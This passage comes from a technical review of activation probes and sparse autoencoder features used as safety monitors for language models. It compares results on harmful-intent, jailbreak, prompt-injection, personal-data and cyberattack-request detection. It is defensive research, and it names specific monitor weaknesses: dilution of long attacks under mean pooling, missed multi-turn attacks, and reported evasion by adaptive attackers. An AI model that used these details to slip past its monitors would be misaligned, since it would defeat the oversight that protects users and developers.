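A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a developer a list of directions in a model's activations, called features, many of which a person can interpret. In principle, the developer could keep the features about harm and drop those about formatting, which could remove even shortcuts that nobody had thought to test for. In most experiments, probes on SAE features have done worse on new data than probes on raw activations. The exceptions differ from the other experiments in several ways.

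### How an SAE rewrites an activation

As described earlier, an SAE's encoder turns an activation *h* into features z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc). Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from them:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt activation ĥ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant. Training minimizes the error ‖h − ĥ‖² while limiting how many features are active at once. The function σ sets every entry to zero except a fixed number of the largest ones in a TopK SAE, or those that exceed a learned threshold in a JumpReLU SAE. The SAE that Fomin used for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which an average of 47 are active on each token.

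Many experimenters select a few features before fitting the probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compute for each feature *j*

d_j = | mean of z_j over positive texts − mean of z_j over negative texts |

on the training data and keep the 16 or 128 features with the largest values. They then fit a logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which can drop some of the remaining features.

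A probe on a single JumpReLU feature is almost an ordinary linear probe. Above the threshold, the feature's value z_j is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, with weights from one row of W_enc. The probe therefore ranks texts like a linear probe whose direction was set by the SAE, except that all texts below the threshold tie. With plenty of labelled data, it is unlikely to beat a trained linear probe on texts similar to the training data. Any advantage should appear on new kinds of data, or when labels are few or wrong.

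In the March 2025 post *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they had expected such an advantage. They had assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and that an SAE would give each concept its own feature or small cluster of features. A probe limited to a few features would then find these concepts and have less capacity to pick up subtle correlations.

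### One hundred and thirteen datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test, on 113 yes-or-no tasks ranging from judging grammar to recognizing front-page headlines. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Their baselines were five kinds of classifier on raw activations, including logistic regression, regression on principal components and a small neural network.

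The experimenters simulated a developer who picks the method with the best validation AUROC for each task, then measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved test results. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the developer picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUROC fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up as little as 5 percent of the examples. When the experimenters flipped up to half of the training labels, a developer couldn't have trusted the validation labels either, so they compared a 128-feature SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage on average.

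An earlier post by the same team reported some benefit with very small or mislabelled training sets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the later results as "substantially more negative".

For eight of the tasks, the experimenters also built test sets of 300 examples that differed from the training data, or reused existing ones. Three changed the language, three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were deliberately extreme versions of standard language tests. On these sets, the SAE probe often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activation.

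One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. When the experimenters translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. A person choosing features by their descriptions would have kept this one, because the description doesn't show that the feature responds mostly to English.

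Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether shortcuts among the selected features explained the failures. For three tasks, they took the eight features with the largest d_j, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe them, and had OpenAI's o1 rank the descriptions by relevance. They told o1 how the test data would differ, which a developer would not normally know. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUROC on new data by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for a task on matching questions to answers. On the third task, identifying politicians, it apparently lowered AUROC by 0.077. (They wrote "increases" but concluded that the task needs all eight features, which only makes sense if AUROC fell.) Both gains were much smaller than the drop in AUROC from familiar to new data, so most of the failure came from features that were relevant but did not work on the new inputs.

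### Harmful intent

Smith and colleagues tested a task much closer to what a safety monitor does. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user wanted something harmful, even if the request came inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's safety training. The training data included harmful requests from HarmBench, some with jailbreaks added, and harmless instructions from Alpaca. It also included harmless prompts made from harmful text, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The new test data used different sources, jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

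A linear probe on raw activations reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new data. Single SAE features could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 features fitted it and did almost perfectly on familiar test data, but noticeably worse than the raw probe on new data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The SAE itself loses some relevant information, and this matters much more on new data than on familiar data. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activation ĥ instead of *h* performed 0.002 worse on familiar test data and 0.048 worse on new data. After the training on chat, the drop on new data was still 0.039.

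The raw probe scored 0.999, so SAE features had almost no room to beat it. The test still counts against them because they failed to close a clear gap. But it doesn't show how they would perform on tasks where raw probes fail.

The raw probe's success is surprising because Wang and colleagues also trained probes on Alpaca and harmful requests, and those probes missed most of AdvBench and HarmBench. But Smith and colleagues had about four times as much training data, removed formatting differences between the two sources, and included harmless prompts that contained harmful text. They also measured how well the probe ranked prompts rather than its accuracy at a fixed threshold. The matched harmless prompts probably helped a good deal, as they did for Kale and Vishwanath's prompt-injection probes.

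### Good features that the training data doesn't identify

Neither kind of probe was dependable on a harder concept. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*. They again used activations from Gemma 2, and trained on 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a passage that may or may not answer it. The best single features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, and the raw probe reached about 0.9.

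On new datasets, the ranking of features and raw probes depended on the type of question. At layer 31, several features and the raw probe worked well on equations that might contain an unknown variable. A few features matched the raw probe on another set of passages. Some features did well on questions about people who might be famous, where the raw probe did badly. The performance of raw probes varied widely on new data, even though probes trained on different samples had similar weights.

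Heindrich and colleagues also searched layer 20 using labels from the new datasets. They found good features for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but these were not the features that training on SQuAD had selected. Combining several SQuAD features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not improve on the best single feature on the other datasets. Yoo and Skapars had the same difficulty with principal components. A good subset existed for each new situation, but finding it required labels from that situation.

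### Reading every token

A harmful passage may occupy only a few tokens of a long prompt, and a probe on the last token can detect it only if the language model has carried information about it to that token. Max-pooling instead takes each feature's highest value over all the tokens. In a preliminary Anthropic report from October 2024, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that max-pooling allowed SAE features to outperform raw activations.

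Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to recognize harmful questions about biological weapons. On a test set translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, the classifier trained on SAE features reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one trained on raw activations. The gap was smaller on the untranslated version. On the "human" dataset, however, raw activations did slightly better. Bricken and colleagues suggest that max-pooling may overfit synthetic data, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt.

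It is also harder to credit the features themselves because a classifier trained only on the residual h − ĥ, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce, did about as well as one trained on the features. Bricken and colleagues did not investigate why, but suspect that the SAE underestimates each feature's strength and so leaves traces of the feature in the residual.

The raw baseline was probably also too weak. Max-pooling suits SAE features, since a feature is normally zero unless something in the text activates it. A single entry of a raw activation usually has no such meaning, and its maximum over a long prompt may reflect an irrelevant token. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that pooling raw entries this way works poorly. They built a stronger baseline, an attention-pooled probe, which computes

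s = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), with a_t = e^(x_t · q) / Σ_u e^(x_u · q)

where x_t is the activation at token *t*. Training learns both directions: *q* determines how much each token counts and *v* scores it. Last-token SAE probes had beaten the raw baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. On 60 of the datasets, max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6 percent of the time, but only 8.7 percent once the baselines could use attention pooling too.

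*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), by Gallifant and colleagues, found that SAE probes outperformed raw-activation baselines on safety-related datasets when they pooled features over tokens, reduced each feature to active or inactive, and used the whole dictionary. The same objection applies here because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, the raw baselines read only one token. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the active-or-inactive step and found no significant benefit. Fomin's score on familiar jailbreak data was similar to that of Gallifant and colleagues, but it fell by about 8 points under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing.

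In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that probes on SAE features outperformed probes on raw activations from GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect violence and harassment in expert-labelled passages, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. They trained an SAE with about 512,000 features on 136 billion tokens of general text, then on 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. The best probes used about 1,000 max-pooled features. The raw probes used either the last token's activations or the maximum of each entry across tokens, so it's unclear whether SAE probes would also outperform raw probes with attention pooling.

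They recommend SAE probes only when the monitor has no computation to spare as it runs. Otherwise they prefer to add a question about the monitored behaviour to the text and fit a probe to the raw activations that follow. This method needed less training data and generalized well, which agrees with the gains David and Fomin got from a similar instruction.

### Personal data in real messages

The strongest case for SAE features comes from a monitor that labels individual tokens. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the monitor, which finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. To protect users' privacy, the developers trained it only on synthetic messages. They tested it on real messages in English and Japanese, which varied more in format and length and contained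 a different mix of personal data.

The monitor uses activations from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, which runs alongside the agent's own model. On the real messages, SAE probes found a larger share of the personal data (higher recall) than ordinary raw probes or attention probes. The attention probes came closer than the raw probes, but still did worse than the SAE probes after extensive tuning. The Anthropic experiments lacked this type of baseline. Rakuten later deployed the SAE probes.

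Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result. The probes also differed in more than their features. The main SAE probe used a random forest and the main raw probe used XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees, though the developers also tested a random forest on raw activations. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller text model, matched the SAE probe when the prediction had to cover exactly the right tokens and beat it when half of them were enough. The report's most striking figures, 96 percent against 51, compare the SAE probe with prompting the same Llama model to find the data, so they don't measure how much SAE features improve on raw activations.

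Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real text may be larger than the shifts in other tests. Its probes label each token, so they need no pooling. The SAE was also relatively small, with eight features per activation entry instead of the more usual 32, and a larger dictionary may split one concept into several narrow features that generalize poorly. Much of the text was also Japanese, which Llama handles less well. On familiar data, SAE probes did better than raw probes in Japanese and mixed text but worse in English. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

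### A probe for refusal

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) does not measure whether restricting a monitor's features makes it more reliable on new inputs, although its results look favourable. The researchers selected features by their effect on the language model instead of by labels. Each feature's direction had to align with a known refusal direction, and removing the feature had to make the model less likely to begin a refusal. Seven features in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B met these conditions for every category of harm studied. The researchers excluded the token that marks the start of the text because its activations are abnormally large and uninformative.

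They then trained probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, and tested them on new harmful requests and on disguised ones that had succeeded in getting a harmful answer. Probes on the refusal features scored 0.86 on Gemma and 0.75 on Llama, while probes on raw activations scored 0.68 and 0.51. But the scoring counted a probe as correct when it classified a successful jailbreak as harmless, because the model had not refused. A monitor for harmful requests should flag those jailbreaks, so the table converts the scores into the share of harmful requests that each probe flagged.

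| Model and probe | Plain harmful requests | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, raw activation | 85% | 48% |
| Gemma, refusal features | 88% | 15% |
| Llama, raw activation | 97% | 97% |
| Llama, refusal features | 83% | 34% |

The raw probe is far better than the refusal features at detecting harmful requests in jailbreaks, especially for Llama. The refusal features are better at showing whether the model is about to refuse. A developer could use both, since a request that only the raw probe flags is likely to be a jailbreak that is working. These results also show a risk in choosing features for their effect on the model, because the monitor may need to detect something other than the model's behaviour.

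### Opposite results on Llama and Gemma

Fomin also ran the LODO test with probes on SAE features, and the results differed between language models.

| Language model | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, SAE | AUROC, raw | AUROC, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 74.5% | 0.912 | 0.838 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.3% | 76.2% | 0.920 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0% | 81.2% | 0.910 | – |

The SAE probe's advantage on Gemma may be due only to a threshold that suited the new datasets better. Gemma's raw probe had a slightly higher AUROC than Llama's but an accuracy 13.5 points lower, so it ranked prompts well but its threshold was poor for those datasets. Without an AUROC for the SAE probe, the result is weak evidence that SAE features improve the ranking.

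The SAE probe's deficit on the smaller Llama model was also not general. It was more accurate than the raw probe on nine of the 17 datasets, and 5.3 points of its 7.3-point overall deficit came from BIPIA, a large set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. Accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1 percent with the raw probe and 26.1 percent with the SAE probe. The SAE read layer 27 and the raw probe layer 31, but this mismatch doesn't explain the overall deficit, since a raw probe at layer 27 reached 82.3 percent. On the 70B model, the SAE probe caught every tool-result injection in InjecAgent, while the raw probe at the same layer caught 28.7 percent, but the SAE probe did worse on several other datasets.

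A classifier could identify a text's source dataset from its SAE features 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 86.4 percent from raw activations at the same layer. A probe trained on SAE features therefore has at least as much opportunity to learn dataset-specific shortcuts as one trained on raw activations.

### What separates the cases

The next table compares the main experiments.

| Task | Text used to train the SAE | Features available to the probe | Raw baselines | Ahead |
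|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight shifted tasks | General | Up to 128 | Logistic regression | Usually raw |
| Harmful intent | General, then chat | 1 to 50 | Linear probe | Raw |
| Answerability | General | One or a small group | Linear probe | Varies by dataset |
| Bioweapons | Extra biology | All | Last token or maximum of each entry | SAE on translated prompts, raw on the "human" set |
| GPT-4o tasks | General, then chat | About 1,000 | Last token or maximum of each entry | SAE |
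| Personal data | English and Japanese web text | All 32,768 | Tree-based and attention probes | SAE |

The advantage of SAE features was clearest when the probe could use a thousand or more of them. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that probes with more features did better. These results therefore provide little support for restricting a monitor to a few features. A probe on 32,768 features has eight times as many inputs as a probe on Llama's 4,096 activation entries, so its advantage must come from how the SAE represents the information. But access to many features doesn't guarantee an advantage, since Fomin's Llama probe could use all 131,072 and still did worse than the raw probe.

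The SAE's training text also affects how well the classifier works. Adding biology text improved the bioweapons classifier on every dataset except the "human" one, and training on chat helped detect harmful intent. Bricken and colleagues also found that the SAE and the classifier must both use the conversation markers from the language model's training. But developers can match the SAE to a domain only if they know the domain in advance. Even when Smith and colleagues trained an SAE on chat, it still performed worse than a linear probe.

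A single English-centred feature failed on French, but classifiers that could use a whole SAE dictionary did well on Korean and Hebrew prompts and on Japanese messages. The other features in a dictionary may cover what one misses. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also differed in their language models, SAEs and tasks.

### Whether a perfect dictionary would help

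Sam Marks, a co-author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argued that probing experiments like these test the hypothesis that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. Marks considered the arguments for that hypothesis somewhat weak from the start. Even if an SAE split every activation into human-understandable concepts with nothing missing, Marks would not necessarily expect a probe on a few of them to generalize much better than a probe on the raw activation.

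The earlier two-feature example supports the objection. Even if a perfect SAE recovered the stable sign x₁ and the shortcut x₂ as separate features, choosing the feature with the larger difference between class means would keep the shortcut. The resulting probe would be less accurate than the full classifier in all three settings. Its accuracy would be 97.7 percent on familiar data, 50 percent if the shortcut lost its link to the label, and 2.3 percent if the link reversed.

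One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the probing result was only one reason the team had lost confidence in SAEs. Other attempts to use them had also failed, their known defects were accumulating, and the few successes seemed contrived. The researcher argued that if SAEs are to be justified by their usefulness, they should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap "implies failure to find the right concepts", either because the SAEs are poor or because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model.

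Both positions can be right. The gap is evidence against using current SAEs for monitors, whatever its cause. But it doesn't show that a better SAE would close it, and Smith and colleagues say in their post that they are no longer sure even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on new data. One explanation they consider is that a dictionary may represent shortcuts just as well as the true signal, in which case making a probe sparse wouldn't favour the signal.

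Marks thinks a fair test would instead have a person decide which features a classifier may use, based on their understanding of the features. The ranking by o1 was a small version of this test, with a language model in place of the person, and it gave small gains on two of three tasks. Fomin's deletion of suspected shortcut features was not such a test, because Fomin selected them using an automatic score.

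Marks gives the example of a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and relies on gender. Once someone has noticed the problem, they can use SAE features to remove gender from the classifier without any data that separates gender from profession. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also works well there, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another participant doubted that developers would often be unable to create the missing data if they put as much effort into that as into interpretability. For monitors, the evidence so far favours creating data, as Kale and Vishwanath did with their matched examples.

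### Finding faults in the training data

SAE features have been more useful for inspecting training data than for restricting probes. In an early version of the harmful-intent experiment, one of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks. Smith and colleagues then noticed that the harmless data contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the probes they reported. The raw probe therefore benefited from the SAE too, and its score of 0.999 might have been lower without it.

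Bricken and colleagues found a feature for academic formatting instructions that pushed their classifier strongly toward "harmless". It was active in 10 to 15 percent of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless. Removing the feature and retraining made the classifier worse on most of the synthetic datasets, which shared the correlation, and made no difference on the "human" dataset. The classifier may not have improved there because it relied on related features instead, as Fomin's seems to have done.

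People may also miss a shortcut if they judge a feature by how often it is active. Six of the 14 suspected shortcuts among the Llama features Fomin examined were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they looked like real signs of an attack. One of these six kept only 3 percent of its weight when a single dataset was left out of training.

Features can also expose wrong labels. On CoLA, a standard test of grammatical judgment, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature active on ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25 percent of the dataset's labels. On the held-out sentences with disputed labels, the single feature matched the vote more often than logistic regression did, probably because the SAE was trained without the labels and so could not learn their errors. This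 could matter for monitors trained on labels from another language model, although SAE probes had no advantage on average when the researchers flipped labels at random.

An ordinary probe can reveal many of the same faults. On a dataset of human and AI-written text, one SAE feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 by responding mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues then applied a logistic regression probe on raw activations to 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text. The tokens it scored highest were also punctuation marks.

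## Wider training data and larger probes, up to deployed monitors

A developer who finds a shortcut in the training data can fix the data instead of restricting the probe's features. Most teams that build monitors for real use have left the features unrestricted and instead added more varied training text, changed how the probe processes long prompts, or given the probe more capacity. Restricting features is only worthwhile if it gives better results than these changes.

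### Training on synthetic text

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, using about 8,000 synthetic messages. When they asked GPT-4o for messages directly, particular words revealed the stakes, so they had it invent situations first. They also asked it to make the high-stakes and low-stakes message in each pair as similar as possible. They then used a word-counting classifier to help find and remove messages dominated by revealing words such as "minor" and "trivial". Probes trained on one language, tone or length of message also worked on the others.

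The main tests used six outside datasets, including chatbot conversations, medical notes, doctor–patient dialogues and records of tool use. All except the tool-use records were natural text. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B reached a mean AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.929 when the same model was prompted to judge the stakes. A classifier based on word statistics did far worse, so vocabulary alone can't explain the probes' success.

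The tests were easier than deployment would be. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and McKenzie and colleagues discarded the texts it rated ambiguous. Even so, the best probe caught only 43 percent of high-stakes texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 55 percent for the best language model. On a mental health dataset not used in development, the probe did worse than almost every language model they tried. The filtering also left some trigger words in the data. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not when the word "emergency" was removed.

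Adding labelled examples from the same sources as the test data improved the probe a good deal. Adding 32 helped, and with more the probe outperformed the prompted 70B model. The synthetic text still helped when 256 real examples were available. A developer who can label a few dozen real conversations therefore has a strong alternative to restricting features.

### How many examples a monitor needs

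Checkervarty (2026) reports in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that the number of training examples a probe needs depends mostly on whether training on one kind of conversation helps it classify other kinds. The experiments covered three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models each wrote training conversations from two prompts. The general prompt only defined the property, while the detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test data.

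The table gives the AUROC of linear probes on Gemma-3-27B, averaged over the four generators. The last column is for the same type of probe trained and tested on separate parts of the test data.

| Property | General, 80 examples | General, 590 | Detailed, 80 | Detailed, 590 | Trained on test sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | at least 0.98 |
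| Instruction followed | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The last column shows that a linear probe on the full activation could do very well in all three cases, but training on the synthetic text did not produce the right weights. For instruction-following, describing the relevant conversations raised AUROC by 0.13 at 590 examples, the largest change in the table at that size.

Training on more text from the general prompt sometimes made the probe worse. With Llama-3.3-70B as the generator, AUROC on instruction-following fell from 0.78 at 80 examples to 0.71 at 590. Fitting noise should matter less as data grows, so this decline suggests the probe was learning something specific to the generated text.

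To compare data needs, Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where A(n) is the AUROC after n examples, L and U are the starting and final levels, and k sets the steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples that delivers half of the improvement. Its median was 22 for both high stakes and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction-following.

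But when Checkervarty trained and tested on a single kind of conversation, the median was only 7 to 11 examples for all three properties. The difference came from how well the probes transferred to other kinds of conversation. A probe trained on one kind of generated conversation reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds for high stakes, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction-following. The three properties ranked in the same order on real examples.

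This leads to a rule of thumb for planning a dataset. If there are K kinds of conversation and the average transfer AUROC is T, the mixed dataset needs about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a dataset of one kind. For instruction-following, with six kinds and a T of 0.80, R is 3, while the measured value was about 5. The estimate fell within a factor of two on 12 of 14 real test sets and 8 of 13 generated ones, so it is only a rough guide.

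For all three properties, the angles between the directions that separated the classes in different kinds were about the same, although transfer differed greatly. This fits Ying and colleagues' finding that the ordinary angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether they agree. A developer therefore can't tell from those angles alone whether one small subspace will work for every kind. Training on all the kinds avoids the need to decide, as it did for the joint probe that Ying and colleagues trained on every type of truth.

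Checkervarty decided when to stop training by using a labelled set drawn from the same sources as the test data, even for the general prompt that was supposed to represent an unknown deployment. This gave the synthetic data an advantage that a developer may not have.

### When unsafe examples are scarce

Generating varied text is harder when a behaviour is rare and there are few real examples to imitate. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether abundant safe examples can make up for the shortage. They trained probes on 1 to 10 spam emails with either 1,750 ordinary emails or only as many ordinary emails as spam. A second task combined a few dishonest replies from Llama-3.3-70B with 340 honest ones.

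For the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the share of spam caught rose by 9 points. But when the spam probes were applied to text messages, the extra emails raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of spam caught by 3 points, or by 6 points with 50 to 150 spam examples. The extra emails presumably taught the probes what ordinary email looks like, which helps little in recognizing ordinary text messages.

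Doubling the positive examples with synthetic spam written by GPT-4o-mini improved performance about as much as doubling them with real spam, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made performance worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes were fitting GPT-4o-mini's style, and they noticed that some of its emails were very similar. They also kept only emails that the monitored model could classify correctly, so the results may not carry over to behaviour that the model recognises less well.

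### Nine test conditions for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues ran the most detailed public test of how probe design affects a monitor intended for deployment. Their monitor flags requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because many legitimate security questions resemble such requests.

The training data consisted of about 3,200 texts, nearly all of them short. The test data had nine parts:

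- ordinary short prompts about coding
- ordinary coding prompts padded with software code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens
- harmless security questions, in single messages and in longer conversations
- attacks in short prompts, long prompts and longer conversations
- attacks altered with published jailbreaks, or rewritten as stories by a language model.

The researchers chose thresholds and the best of 100 random starts using only short validation prompts, none of which appeared in training or testing. The ordinary prompts used for validation were unrelated to coding and came from a different Google product than the ordinary prompts used for training. This is stricter than the common practice of tuning on data that resembles the test data, and closer to what a developer faces.

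To compare designs with one number, Kramár and colleagues used the weighted error

E = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where eᵢ is the error rate on one part of the data. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. One additional point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore costs as much as ten points of missed attacks. These weights don't reproduce the published totals from the nine published rates. For the simplest probe they give 12.3 percent, about twice the reported 6.2, perhaps because some parts combine several datasets. The individual rates are a safer guide.

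The table gives a selection of those rates, in percent.

| Monitor | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Reported weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of tokens | 0.5 | 8.2 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 13.6 | 75.4 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
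| Attention | 0.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.5 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 4.9 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 2.4 |
| Attention in rolling windows | 1.2 | 11.5 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.6 |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 7.8 | 3.3 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.4 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 82.1 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 38.1 |
| Designed by AlphaEvolve | 1.7 | 6.6 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.0 |

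### Why the pooling rule matters

The first two rows use the same kind of linear probe, trained in the same way. They differ only in how they combine token scores when the monitor runs. The moving average starts at zero and updates at each token as

M_t = ½s_t + ½M_(t−1)

where s_t is the token's score, and the monitor uses the highest value that M reaches. This change reduced missed long attacks from 99.1 to 1.7 percent without altering which features the probe could use. It also greatly increased false alarms.

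The mean fails on long prompts because the other tokens dilute the request. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up only one part in 9,000 of the average. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, has the same problem to a lesser degree. If it gives each token of the request 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request gets 99 percent of the total weight when there are 900 ordinary tokens, but only 10 percent when there are 900,000.

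MultiMax avoids dilution by using the highest token score instead of the average. Each of its several heads scores tokens along its own direction, and MultiMax adds up the heads' highest scores. But a long prompt creates many more chances for a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores high enough to trigger an alarm, and tokens are independent, a 900-token prompt triggers a false alarm 0.09 percent of the time and a 900,000-token prompt does so 59 percent of the time. A larger probe can also be much worse. Doubling the number of heads from 10 to 20 raised false alarms on ordinary long prompts from 8 to 82 percent.

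As a compromise, the rolling-window design computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest. A short request can fill a window however long the prompt is, and a single odd token has less influence than under MultiMax. The probe missed 3.0 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of ordinary long prompts, although it was trained only on short text.

Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as using a better pooling rule, but cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the training hardware's memory.

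Neither the probe trained on long prompts nor the rolling-window probe solved the other shifts. They still missed 29 and 26 percent of multi-turn attacks, respectively. The training data contained only 41 such attacks. Some linear and MultiMax variants caught nearly all multi-turn attacks, but only by flagging most harmless security conversations too. No design was best on every part of the test. Across the published experiments, attackers who adapted their prompts to a monitor could still get some harmful requests past it.

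Some of the errors may come from the thresholds. Kramár and colleagues set them on short prompts, and scores may rise or fall with length even if attacks still rank above harmless text. The paper doesn't give AUROC for these nine conditions, so readers can't tell from the error rates how much of the error comes from poor ranking and how much from unsuitable thresholds.

The linear probes may also have been unnecessarily weak. On public classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, linear probes from the same training code had a median AUROC of 0.81, while an ordinary logistic regression reached 0.94 and an attention probe 0.975. Kramár and colleagues suspect they had tuned the code for larger probes. Poor training makes the gap between the simple and larger probes hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain the dilution.

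The ranking also depends on the weight given to missed attacks. With a weight of 1 instead of 5, the ordinary attention probe missed 92 percent of long attacks but still came third overall, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to eighth. Kramár and colleagues first used a weight of 1 but changed it because it led to too many missed attacks.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A language model usually classifies unfamiliar text more accurately than a probe but takes far more compute. A cascade runs the probe on everything and the language model only where it is needed. In the version for Gemini, the probe has two thresholds. A prompt that scores below the lower threshold passes, one that scores above the upper threshold triggers an alarm, and anything in between goes to the language model. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the lowest error, below that of either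 the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

A cascade of a probe and a language model can outperform both because the two make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found this even when the language model was weaker than the probe. They sent the language model the texts whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. The cascade matched some language models with a third to a half of the compute, but did not improve on the best one. The median is a reasonable cutoff in their tests because half of the texts are high-stakes. In real traffic, where unsafe text is rare, the median text is clearly safe, and they don't recommend this rule for deployment.

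A cascade can strengthen the case for restricting a probe, because a false alarm at the first stage only uses some computation. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a false positive rate of 20 to 40 percent could be acceptable there. In the earlier two-feature example, at a 1 percent false positive rate, restriction caught more unsafe texts only if the shortcut had lost its link to the label in more than 67 percent of traffic. At a 20 percent rate, that threshold falls to about 26 percent. The full classifier then catches nearly 100 percent of unsafe texts on familiar data and 52 percent where the link is lost, while the stable feature alone catches 88 percent in both.

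The first stage also limits what the cascade can catch, because an attack that gets a very low score from the probe never reaches the language model. A first-stage probe therefore needs above all to avoid giving very low scores to unfamiliar attacks, and this is where a stable feature would be most valuable.

### Retraining part of the monitored model

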